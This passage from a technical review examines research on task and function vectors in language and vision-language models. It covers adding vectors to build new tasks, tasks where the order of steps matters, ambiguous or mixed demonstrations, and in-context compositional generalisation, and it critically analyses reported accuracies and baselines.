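The square root keeps the total size of the change the same no matter how many tokens share it. Without the split, image tokens would receive most of the change because there are so many of them. In Idefics2, before any training, the last token and the answer cue accounted for 76% of the gradient on a flower task but would have received less than 2% of a shared update.

The two vectors contain about 8,000 numbers in these models. Idefics2 scored 73.4% on the question-answering dataset VQAv2 using the vectors, compared with 47.6% without examples and 67.4% with eight examples. The method averaged 91.5% across Hendel and colleagues' 18 text tasks and five language models, compared with 90.8% for 15 examples in the prompt.

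To see what each vector does, Ding and colleagues added them to Idefics2 separately and together, without retraining the model. With the context vector alone, the model ranked the correct answer first among the possible answers on 10% more of the VQAv2 questions. But it produced the correct answer on only 0.3% of them, because it usually began with something that wasn't an answer. The readout vector alone made the model answer. Adding both vectors gave the best results for both ranking and producing answers.

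The context vector seems to make the model's answers depend more on what the picture shows. On yes/no questions whose correct answer was "no", the model wrongly said "yes" 45% of the time with the readout vector alone and 26% with the context vector added. It still said "yes" about 80% of the time when that was correct, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to say "no". Replacing the picture with an unrelated one also hurt the model's performance more when the context vector was present.

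The vectors divide the work this way because they were trained together, but the task doesn't strictly require it. When Ding and colleagues trained a context vector alone, Idefics2 scored 72.8% on VQAv2, close to the 73.5% it reached with both vectors in the same comparison. A single vector can evidently learn both to improve the choice of answer and to get the model to produce it. The second vector mattered much more on the text tasks, where the pair outperformed one shared vector by about 28 to 44 points, depending on the task.

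Many of the correct answers were already present inside the model without the vectors. On 10% to 58% of questions, across seven combinations of VLM and dataset, the correct first token was the logit lens's top token at some point in the last 40% of layers, but the model did not output it. With the vectors, the models produced that token in 73% to 95% of these cases. Some apparent failures to learn from image examples may therefore be failures to produce an answer in the expected form. This applies less to the odd-one-out puzzle, where models already get almost half the answers right without examples.

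### Where the task is held

Like a soft prompt, the two trained vectors at the input show where an outside change can trigger the task, but their success doesn't show that the model normally represents the task there. The averaged head outputs are closer to what the model forms from examples, since they come from runs with examples in the prompt. But REINFORCE selects the heads where replacing the output works best, and these may not be the heads an ordinary run relies on most.

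A context vector can change how the model processes the picture and the question, as well as what information it draws from them at the last token. A vector at the last token can change only the latter, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. When Ding and colleagues let the context vector affect later tokens only in layers 12 to 15 of Idefics2's 32 layers, it still produced 94% of its gain on yes/no questions. When they let it affect later tokens only in layers 20 to 31, it produced almost none. The last token's attention to the picture also increased most in layers 12 to 15.

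If the models that Wang and Li studied work in a similar way, a rule that reaches the last token only in the late layers would arrive after most of the model's attention to the query has taken place. This would explain how a model could extract the rule from image examples and still answer as if it had not. Nikankin and colleagues addressed a similar delay by copying later image states back into earlier layers, and the same method would be worth testing on the images in few-shot examples.

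## Building a new task by adding vectors

If a model represents "name the capital" separately from "use the last item in the list", adding vectors for the two should make it name the capital of the last country listed, even though no prompt has demonstrated that task. Each vector here stands for a different task, unlike in the sums that Wang and colleagues built from several examples of one task.

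### Sums have no order

In sequential composition, the model applies one function to the result of another, as in g(f(x)). In additive composition, a researcher adds the vectors for f and g, and the model acts on the sum. The order of the steps often matters in a sequence but can't matter in a sum:

g(f(x)) ≠ f(g(x)) in general, but v_f + v_g = v_g + v_f

For instance, reversing "stone" and then capitalizing the first letter gives "Enots", while capitalizing first and then reversing gives "enotS". The summed vector is the same for both tasks, so the model has to respond to "stone" the same way in each. It may tend to apply the steps in one order and get that task right, but its average accuracy across both can't exceed 50%.

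Many combined tasks avoid this problem because their parts commute, so the order doesn't matter. To find the capital of the last country in a list, we can pick the last country and name its capital, or name every country's capital and pick the last one. Checking whether an object is red and a cube also gives the same answer in either order. The main experiments on adding task vectors all use combinations of this kind. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) therefore lists order as something Todd and colleagues did not test.

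### The capital of the last country

Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for three tasks: copying the first item ("Italy"), copying the last item ("France") and naming the capital of the first country ("Rome"). They then built a vector for the capital of the last country ("Paris"):

v(last-capital) = v(last-copy) + v(first-capital) − v(first-copy)

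To see why they subtract, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part for which item to select, a part for what to do with it, and a remainder r that all list tasks share. Then

(last + copy + r) + (first + capital + r) − (first + copy + r) = last + capital + r

Without the subtraction, the result would also contain "first" and "copy", and it would contain r twice.

This test is fairly demanding because the right answer differs from what any of the three original vectors should produce. Todd and colleagues built vectors for seven other tasks in the same way. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a vector extracted from such prompts, and with the composed vector.

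| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| First letter, capitalized | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

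The composed vector did better than the extracted one on every task except French, and better than prompting with ten examples on three tasks. The reason is unclear. The extracted vector came only from prompts that GPT-J had answered correctly, so wrong answers on those prompts can't explain its low scores. The composed vector may do better because it is longer. Scaling both vectors to the same length would test this.

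But the composed vector also failed on several tasks, including some that GPT-J can do well. On past tense and plurals, it scored 29%, while GPT-J scored about 90% with examples in the prompt. The results for two Llama 2 models are also uneven.

| Task, applied to the last item | 13B: ten examples | 13B: extracted | 13B: composed | 70B: ten examples | 70B: extracted | 70B: composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
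| Antonym | 53% | 26% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalize | 94% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Country to capital | 86% | 73% | 37% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| English to French | 75% | 32% | 12% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Present to past | 96% | 22% | 24% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Singular to plural | 89% | 43% | 53% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| First letter, capitalized | 85% | 89% | 89% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Product to company | 47% | 44% | 60% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

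In the 70B model, the composed vector matched or beat the extracted one on all eight tasks. It scored only 17% on French, but this is weak evidence against addition because the extracted vector also failed there. Addition failed most clearly in the 13B model, where the composed vector scored 37% on capitals and the extracted one scored 73%. In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the extracted one on the same task, so whether addition works doesn't depend on the task alone.

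Todd and colleagues suggest that some of these compositions work because selecting a word and transforming it are different mechanisms that a vector can trigger separately. All eight tasks combine a selection with a transformation, so none adds two transformations that would both change the same word, such as putting it in the past tense and translating it into French.

The results also don't show that the "last" part of the vector affects the output. An ordinary country-to-capital vector, taken from prompts with one country each, might also produce "Paris", because the last country in the list is closest to where the model answers. Adding that vector to the same lists would be a simple control.

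### Two attributes of one object

Shi and colleagues tested addition alone in vision-language models. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and GQA, a set of questions about photographs. One example prompt pairs a picture with "red cube" and the answer "no", so the task is apparently to judge whether the phrase fits the picture. They added the vectors for two or three single attributes, such as color and material, and compared the sum with a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and with a sum of randomly chosen attribute vectors.

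The table shows accuracy for Idefics, the strongest of the three models in these tests. Each score is an average over three random seeds with 200 test questions. The number after ± is the spread over seeds, which the paper gives only for pairs.

| Attributes | Extracted | Summed | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: color, material | 72 ± 4% | 90 ± 1% | 22 ± 3% |
| CLEVR: color, size | 85 ± 12% | 63 ± 24% | 44 ± 5% |
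| CLEVR: shape, color | 97 ± 3% | 76 ± 34% | 41 ± 2% |
| CLEVR: shape, position | 69 ± 39% | 67 ± 16% | 39 ± 7% |
| CLEVR: size, position | 44 ± 21% | 56 ± 32% | 37 ± 5% |
| CLEVR: shape, material | 70 ± 11% | 71 ± 9% | 40 ± 7% |
| CLEVR: shape, size | 74 ± 10% | 67 ± 14% | 42 ± 7% |
| CLEVR: size, material | 51 ± 13% | 49 ± 12% | 38 ± 6% |
| CLEVR: position, material | 60 ± 12% | 61 ± 11% | 40 ± 6% |
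| CLEVR: color, position | 63 ± 14% | 65 ± 12% | 43 ± 7% |
| GQA: shape, color | 65 ± 10% | 69 ± 10% | 21 ± 5% |
| GQA: shape, material | 62 ± 11% | 64 ± 10% | 37 ± 5% |
| GQA: color, material | 60 ± 10% | 62 ± 9% | 21 ± 5% |
| CLEVR: color, size, material | 86% | 96% | 58% |
| CLEVR: shape, color, size | 87% | 90% | 56% |
| CLEVR: shape, color, position | 77% | 52% | 37% |
| CLEVR: shape, material, position | 57% | 62% | 43% |

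Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in these models can be added to produce a vector for a new task. Across the ten CLEVR pairs, the summed vectors averaged 66.5%, compared with 68.5% for the extracted vectors and 38.6% for random sums.

However, the random sums are a weak baseline. If half the correct answers are "yes", guessing would score 50%, which is higher than any random sum of two vectors scored. The summed vector for size and material scored 49%, so it would be no better than guessing. The summed vector for size and position averaged 56%, but with a spread of 32 points over three seeds, we can't distinguish it from guessing either.

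A vector could score well by making the model check only one of the two attributes. Suppose half the answers are "yes", and the rest are split equally between pictures with the wrong color, the wrong material, and both wrong. A model that checked only the color would be right on every "yes" and two-thirds of the "no" answers, or 83% overall. Among the summed vectors for pairs, only the one for color and material scored higher. The real mix of answers may differ, so it would be more informative to report accuracy separately for pictures in which exactly one attribute fits, such as a red sphere for the phrase "red cube".

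The color and material pair, at 90%, is therefore the best evidence for addition. But part of its advantage over the extracted vector's 72% may come from a stronger intervention, as with the instruction and demonstration vectors that Davidson and colleagues added. Doubling the extracted vector would test this.

The two weaker models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, did much worse with summed vectors on CLEVR.

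| CLEVR pair | LLaVA: extracted | LLaVA: summed | Qwen2-VL: extracted | Qwen2-VL: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, material | 11 ± 19% | 17 ± 18% | 68 ± 1% | 19 ± 11% |
| Color, size | 12 ± 11% | 14 ± 12% | 69 ± 7% | 22 ± 8% |
| Shape, color | 10 ± 17% | 18 ± 16% | 35 ± 8% | 18 ± 10% |
| Shape, position | 81 ± 0% | 22 ± 9% | 59 ± 12% | 23 ± 9% |
| Size, position | 95 ± 0% | 27 ± 10% | 90 ± 8% | 25 ± 11% |

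All ten summed vectors scored well below 50%. Shi and colleagues relate the differences between models to how well each model already performs the tasks. This doesn't explain LLaVA's result on size and position, where it scored 95% both with examples in the prompt and with the extracted vector, but only 27% with the sum. On GQA, the summed vectors did better in both models, scoring 58% to 69%, within four percentage points of the extracted vectors.

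The Qwen2-VL results also show that vectors can point in similar directions without having the same effect. In the layers that Shi and colleagues compared, the cosine similarity between summed and extracted vectors was 0.85 to 0.90 in Qwen2-VL, higher than the 0.74 to 0.83 in Idefics, where addition worked better. Random sums in Qwen2-VL had a similarity of 0.76 to 0.80 to the extracted vectors, so most of the resemblance probably comes from what all the prompts share. The paper also reports that the summed and extracted vectors affected largely the same attention heads, with seven of the top ten in common. This overlap could also come from the shared format, since there is no figure for random sums to compare it with.

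### Weighting the parts by an example

The sums so far give every part a fixed weight. Fu and colleagues instead inferred the weights from one example. They had function vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of", and wanted the model to find objects in diagonal positions, such as above and to the right. Given a picture in which y₁ is diagonal to x₁, they set each relation's weight to

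w_t = P(y₁ | x₁, v_t) / Σ P(y₁ | x₁, v_t′)

where P(y₁ | x₁, v_t) is the probability that the model names y₁ when v_t is added, and the sum in the denominator runs over all four relations. If the probabilities are 0.30 for "above", 0.20 for "right of" and 0.05 for each of the others, the weights are about 0.50, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08. The researchers then added the weighted sum of the vectors to a run on a new picture.

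With this vector, OpenFlamingo scored 16.8% and Qwen3-VL 45.1%, compared with 8.1% and 28.7% with four examples in the prompt. The vector evidently contains useful information about the diagonal relation. But each picture presumably has one object in each of the four diagonal positions, so a model that followed only "above" could pick between two objects and be right half the time. Comparing the weighted sum with the best single vector would show how much the second direction contributes.

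### Negation in unfamiliar sentences

Another test of compositional ability is whether one vector works on new combinations of words. Someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat", a property philosophers call systematicity. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) took negated sentences from real reviews, used some to extract vectors from GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, and tested the vectors on others with different word combinations.

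In one task, the model had to find the negation cue, which was "not", "no" or "n't". In the other, it had to find the cue's scope, the part of the sentence that the cue negates. For "I do not call customer service often", the answer in one format was "not call customer service often". In a second format, the model had to put brackets around the scope, and in a third, it had to give only the scope's last word.

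With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-J found the cue in 62.0% of the sentences and Qwen3 in 64.3%, both slightly below the 64.7% that always answering "not" would score. On scope, GPT-J scored 56.9% and Qwen3 76.0%, compared with 55.7% for copying everything from the cue to the end of the sentence. When they had to give only the last word of the scope, they scored 24.5% and 32.6%, well below the 56.9% for always giving the last word of the sentence.

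Yanaka and Yamamoto then removed the examples and injected either a function vector or a task vector. They counted only sentences that the model had answered correctly when given examples. On the cue task, the vectors recovered about 90% of these answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. On the scope tasks, they recovered 0% to 50%.

The success on cues is weak evidence of systematicity. Most of the sentences contain "not", and the models given examples did no better than they would have by always answering "not", so a vector that only made the model output "not" could recover most of the correct answers. Separate results for "no" and "n't" would show whether the vector makes the model identify the cue. Finding the scope depends more on the structure of the sentence, and the vectors mostly failed at it. Long answers may explain part of this failure, but not all of it, because the vectors also had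 little effect in GPT-J when the answer was a single word.

### A test in which order matters

The successful sums show that a model can sometimes act on two compatible pieces of task information at once. This is a limited form of composition, closer to meeting two conditions than to carrying out a procedure. Some of the attribute results may not require even this ability, because vectors for similar tasks share an answer format and a single attribute is often enough to get the right answer.

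A harder test would combine two operations that don't commute and that use the same kind of input and output. "Add 10" and "double" are a convenient pair. For the query 7, there are four possible answers of interest:

- 34 if the model adds 10 and then doubles;
- 24 if it doubles and then adds 10;
- 17 if it only adds 10;
- 14 if it only doubles.

The researcher would extract a vector for each operation from separate prompts, combine them for both orders, and count how often each answer appears. Answers of 17 or 14 would show that only one vector had taken effect. A plain sum can be right at most half the time across the two orders. To do better, the intervention would have to encode the order, for instance by adding one vector at an earlier layer than the other.

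Counting one-step answers matters because models often perform only one operation even when the prompt demonstrates both. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping two words, along with examples of the two combined. Adding more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered accuracy on the combined task. The models were more likely to perform only one of the simple tasks when the prompt contained more examples of it.

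The failure of a combined vector means little unless the model can also do the combined task from ordinary examples. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested this ability on 18 two-step tasks, including adding 10 and then doubling. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the examples for which it could do each step separately, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% for the largest, and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini.

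A correct answer doesn't show that the model carried out both steps. When Khandelwal and Pavlick had a model give the Spanish antonym of a word, the logit lens showed the English antonym in the middle layers before the Spanish one. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear before the year, so the model may have gone directly from the film to the year. A test of combined vectors should therefore also look for the intermediate result, such as 17 when the model has to add 10 to 7 and double the sum, although the model could also reach 34 without 17 by doubling 7 and adding 20.

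Matrices can also represent the order of operations, since multiplying them in a different order can give a different result. Serval fitted a matrix and an added offset for each operation to the hidden states of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, using questions about days of the week. Applying the operator for one day later and then the one for two days later gave the answer for three days later in 63% to 67% of cases, about as often as an operator fitted directly to three days. However, these shifts give the same answer in either order, so the result doesn't test whether the operators can represent order.

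Serval tested whether it could predict how an image encoder's representation would differ between the two orders of a pair of changes, such as enlarging an object about the center of the picture and moving it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is as good as predicting no difference, combining operators fitted to each change separately scored −0.43 in one layer of the encoder DINOv2. A predictor fitted directly to the difference scored 0.83, so the initial representation contained the necessary information. When Serval also fitted the operators to pictures that had already undergone the other change, their score rose to 0.65.

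A task vector could have the same weakness, because prompts that demonstrate "double" on ordinary numbers contain no examples of doubling a number that exists only as an intermediate result in the model's hidden state.

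## When the prompt leaves the task open

A researcher who adds two task vectors has already decided which task the model should perform. An underspecified prompt, whose examples and instructions fit more than one task, leaves that decision to the model. This can happen in three ways:

- Every demonstration fits two tasks. After "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", the query "Australia" could call for the capital, Canberra, or the largest city, Sydney. An ideal reasoner would keep both possibilities open and, if it could, ask which one the user meant.
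- The demonstrations come from different tasks. After "France → Paris" and "Japan → JAPAN", the query "Chile" could call for "Santiago" or "CHILE". An ideal reasoner would divide the probability according to how often each task seems to occur, or ask.
- The demonstrations show the parts of a task but never the whole. Some examples replace two words with their opposites, others swap two words, and the query calls for both operations. An ideal reasoner would recombine the parts.

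### When every example fits two tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous prompts. Each sentence in a prompt had two features that could determine its label, X or Y. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location.

In one experiment, the prompt contained one sentence with each label and a third sentence to classify. The answer depended on the instruction because the examples could not show which feature mattered. People and many models scored about 50% when the instruction didn't name the feature. When it did, people were almost perfect, and two OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both size and feedback training seemed necessary, since the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model without feedback training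 did poorly, as did smaller models with it.

People also had their own expectations. They scored 100% on the negation task ("may" or "may not") even when the instruction didn't mention negation. Models have similar biases. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models showed a strong bias toward sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. In Bayesian terms, this bias is a prior, which an ideal reasoner would also have.

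In another experiment, Tamkin and colleagues increased the number of labeled examples from zero to twenty. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but every model fell well short of an oracle that guesses until the examples rule out one feature and is always right after that. The models were even further from an ideal Bayesian, which would beat the oracle because the two features sometimes imply the same label. If the features vary independently, they agree on half of the sentences, so a Bayesian could score 75% after a single example.

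A model can learn to handle this kind of ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the plain 175-billion-parameter model on only 272 ambiguous prompts from four of their six tasks. The model then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help, so the improvement came from the ambiguity rather than practice with the format.

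These scores don't show whether a model keeps both possibilities open internally. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tests this in small transformers trained on sequences from three known tasks, such as rolls of three differently biased dice. In the middle layers, the hidden state was approximately

h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average state at that position, θₖ is the vector for task k, and ν encodes the current token. The weights βₖ are at least zero and add up to one, and they closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior as the sequence grew. When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the outputs moved toward the corresponding mixture of predictions. For sequences from Markov chains, the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Assigning the weights to the wrong tasks left it at 0.14 to 0.20, so the effect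 depends on the individual vectors and not just on the plane they span.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received between 0 and 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the right persona rose from one-third to 0.95. The researchers did not change these persona weights to test whether the model's answers would follow. The starting value is also little evidence of uncertainty, because the three task vectors are defined relative to their average and so sum to zero. Equal weights therefore can't be distinguished from no information about the task.

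### Asking instead of guessing

Neither the people nor the models in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments could ask what the task was. If two tasks are equally likely and give different answers, a guess between them is right half the time. A question that identifies the task is then worth asking if the burden of asking is less than half the benefit of a right answer.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but seldom request clarification when they simply receive the question. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made the answers more accurate, but it also made the models less likely to ask for more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

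Telling a model to ask is not enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. Their models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't bring out the missing information. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one of which measures how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log p(correct answer | query and reply) − log p(correct answer | query)

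A separate, frozen model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log 1.8, or about 0.59. If a question is vague and the reply leaves the probability at 0.5, the gain is zero. On three sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way did better than the strongest competing method, which used a larger model.

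Human behavior is an imperfect standard here. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that in dialogues about building with blocks, people rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while language models sometimes did, for instance by offering two readings of "the previous one". All three of these works concern ambiguous questions or instructions. It is less clear whether a model would ask about ambiguous demonstrations, where nothing in the wording shows that there is a choice.

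### When the examples come from different tasks

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each task in random order. In one mixture, the tasks were to give a country's capital, its continent and its name in uppercase. In all four mixtures, every model typically assigned appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The researchers call this task superposition.

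The probabilities didn't always match the mix of examples in the prompt, however. When a prompt contained equal numbers of sums with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers to "91 + 83" probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, in lower or upper case, all three models gave the last letter almost no probability. Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models' probabilities generally matched the mix more closely.

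A small GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch, followed this pattern even more closely. It learned to return one character from an eight-character string, such as the second or the sixth. Each training prompt contained only one task. When the researchers mixed examples of two tasks, the output probabilities roughly matched the proportions of the examples, so an even split gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

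A Bayesian who assumes that every prompt has a single task would behave differently. Suppose six examples show one task and four show another, and the tasks are equally likely beforehand. If each example multiplies the odds of its task by 99, as "go → went" did earlier, the odds in favor of the majority task are 99², or 9,801 to 1. A reasoner who believes that each example comes from a randomly chosen task would instead give the majority task about 60%, but the small model's training included no mixed prompts from which it could learn this. Averaging over the examples would produce such proportions without any belief about mixtures. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the examples.

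Xiong and colleagues also found signs of averaging in the task vectors of Llama-3 8B. On a plot whose axes they chose to separate the tasks, vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the individual tasks, roughly where the proportions would put them. They then injected the average

V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

into queries without examples. The model gave probability to the answers of both tasks, and changing λ shifted the balance. But the averages also produced more irrelevant outputs than real mixed prompts did, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. When V₁ and V₂ stood for translating a number into German and Italian, the two translations were usually the likeliest outputs, even though irrelevant outputs had a large share of the total probability. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging can produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

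A vector halfway between two tasks could therefore represent either uncertainty about which task is right or an estimate that both occur equally often. Both interpretations would give the same probabilities for the next answer. Adding a single example that fits only one of the tasks should distinguish them, because it would remove the uncertainty but hardly change the estimated proportion.

The mixture also tends to disappear after the first token, as the model continues with a single task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". A user therefore sees one answer and no sign of the alternatives.

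### When the example doesn't fit the query

A demonstration can also be perfectly clear and still show the wrong task. Suppose a user supplies a photograph before and after the removal of rain, together with a new photograph that is hazy. The model could imitate the example or work out from the new photograph that it should remove haze. Xia, Zhang and Tu (2025), in *T2T-VICL*, study such mismatches among 12 image tasks, including removing shadows, adding color and brightening dark pictures. Their method has three steps:

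1. A vision-language model with 32 billion parameters receives before-and-after pictures from two tasks and describes how the changes differ, without naming either task.
2. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, learns to write these descriptions from the example pair and the new picture alone, without its corrected version.
3. An image-editing model receives the example pair, the new picture and the description, and produces the result.

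Xia and colleagues compared these descriptions with a fixed instruction on 21 combinations of tasks. A vision-language model rated each output from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction and how good it looked. The average rating rose from 5.9 to 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 7.2 to 7.8 for Seedream 4.0. Every combination improved with both models. Gemini's gains ranged from 0.1 points, when the example showed shadow removal and the query needed reflection removal, to 3.1 points, when the example showed filling in missing areas and the query needed a change of style.

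Other measures were less favorable. In all nine combinations that the researchers put in a weaker group, the descriptions made Gemini's output less similar, pixel by pixel, to the correct picture. Every output in this comparison was the best of ten attempts, chosen by its similarity to the correct picture, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

The comparison shows that better text helps, but not that the mismatched example does. A description of the haze in the new picture might work just as well without an example. Removing the example pair and keeping the description could test this. Xia and colleagues look only at the outputs, so their results don't show whether the model forms a vector for the demonstrated task, the required task or both.

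*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) studies a similar situation in a language model. It measures how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories of one task when the prompt contains examples of another. At the last token, more mismatched examples made the categories easier to separate in the earlier layers and harder in the later ones. Matching examples made them easier to separate from layer 12 to the end. The early benefit probably comes from having more sentences of the same kind in the prompt, while the later layers mainly keep what the demonstrated task requires.

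### When the prompt shows only the parts

*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) proposes a test for prompts that show only the simple tasks that make up a combined task. Under this test, a model has compositional ability if it is more accurate on the combined task when given examples of both simple tasks than when given examples of either one alone.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on combinations of this kind. In one, an asterisk before two words means "replace both with their opposites", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The researchers included 2 to 30 examples of each simple task and zero to ten examples of the combination, so only some of the prompts lacked examples of the combination. In Llama-13B, the drop in accuracy described earlier averaged 7.5% as the number of simple examples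 went from 2 to 30.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model matches the query to examples of one of the three tasks and performs that task, with each task's probability depending on how many examples it has. This resembles superposition, which suits a mixed prompt but not a query that combines tasks, because dividing the probability between "opposite" and "swap" gives answers that apply only one of them.

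The number of examples can't fully explain the results. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combination, the combination makes up only 3% of the examples, yet the models scored between 33% and 81%. The symbols evidently help too, because adding simple examples made little difference when the combined examples and the query used symbols that the simple examples didn't have.

Writing out the intermediate step didn't reliably help. For "Grow Respect" with both symbols, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" but then applied both operations again and answered "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues therefore tried labeling the steps. They labeled the parts of an opposites example "Step 1" and "Step 2" and marked "Step 3" as missing, while in a swap example "Step 1" was missing. With the same mix of 30, 30 and 2 examples, average accuracy over the 12 models was 63.6% with plain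 examples, 66.7% with intermediate steps and 73.4% with labeled steps. Accuracy was higher with labeled steps than with plain examples in 11 of the 12 models. But the labels also show where each part belongs, which is much of what the model would otherwise have to infer.

Knowing the structure can make a task much easier to infer. If a task has three steps and each could be any of ten operations, there are 1,000 possible tasks. A learner that knows which step each example belongs to only has to choose among ten operations three times.

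Training can teach a transformer to use this structure. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on three related functions:

aˣ mod P, then bˣ mod P, then b^(aˣ) mod P

"Mod P" means the remainder after division by P, which was 59 in the main experiments. Each prompt contained examples of the two simple functions and then of their combination, with the same hidden a and b throughout. The test used pairs of a and b that had never occurred together in training. On the first combined query, before any combined example, the model made far fewer errors than a model trained without the simple examples in the same prompt.

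The model has to infer the rule behind the first set of examples and use it in a different way, because it can't succeed here by feeding one demonstrated answer into the other function. Take P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2. The first function gives 9 mod 7 = 2, and using 2 as the exponent gives 5² mod 7 = 4. The correct answer is 5⁹ mod 7 = 6. Powers of 5 modulo 7 repeat every six steps, so the smaller exponent that gives the correct answer is 9 mod 6 = 3.

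Linear classifiers could recover b and the required exponent from the hidden states, most accurately in layers five and six of eight. When Lee and colleagues followed the simple examples with a combination that used different values of a and b from those examples, models trained with only a few combined examples failed completely. A model trained with 16 combined examples and only four of each part did slightly better, so it had also learned to infer the combination directly. The results show that a transformer can recombine parts in context, but these models had learned in training that the last function always combines the first two.

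Writing out intermediate steps can extend this to many more combinations. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) trained transformers to tell whether the number of ones at a set of secret positions in a string is odd. Each set of positions is a separate task. When the model wrote out intermediate steps, training on 122 tasks was enough for it to handle about 6,400 unseen ones. The paper also used a linear classifier to look for the next secret position in the hidden state. Finding it there would suggest that the model works on one part at a time.

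### Do task vectors explain the combination?

A model could infer the right combination and still fail to carry it out. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, demonstrate this in small transformers. Each of their tasks is a small neural network whose weights are a sum of up to six modules:

W(z) = Σₘ zₘθₘ

The modules θₘ are the same for every task, and the code z determines how much of each to use. The transformer received examples of inputs and outputs but never z. It did well on combinations of modules from training but failed on new combinations, even though a linear decoder trained only on the familiar combinations could recover z for the new ones from the residual stream.

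Kobayashi and colleagues then had the transformer pass its output to a second network, which used it to build the weights for the task. This forced the model to infer the task before applying it, much like the split between A and f in Hendel and colleagues' account of task vectors. With this change, the model handled new combinations. But the second network had the same form as the process that generated the tasks, so the researchers had built in much of the solution. The modified model also failed on tasks made from unfamiliar modules, while the ordinary transformer had modest success.

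The evidence is less direct in language models. On the opposites-and-swap task, Liu and colleagues found that attention outputs in three middle layers of Mistral-7B were about as similar between simple and combined queries as within each group. On a combined task that the model did well, the outputs were much less similar between the two kinds of query. This suggests that the model has to represent them differently to do well, but the comparison doesn't show which difference produces the right answer.

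Other results suggest that combined tasks often don't reduce to one familiar vector. Li and colleagues found that in tasks with several answers separated by commas, a vector from the colon did not carry the later parts, but vectors from the matching commas partly restored them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* examines word tasks with an unnatural change to the input or the answer. In nearly all of the 12 language models tested, the hidden states for these variants were almost orthogonal to the space spanned by the vectors for the familiar tasks. If a variant's vector were the sum of a familiar vector and an equally long, orthogonal one for the change, half of its squared length would lie in that space. But the measurement is only observational, and the unusual words could add components of their own.

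Researchers have tested whether adding vectors can produce a new task, and whether models can perform a new task after seeing its parts. It is still a conjecture that language models combine task vectors to perform the new task from its parts. A direct test would take the vector from the last delimiter of a prompt that contains only opposites and swap examples, and inject it into a combined query without any examples. One-step answers would suggest that the vector is only a mixture of the two tasks. If the model gave the combined answer, and removing one task's examples from the original prompt made it lose only that step, the vector would have carried both parts in a form that the model could combine.
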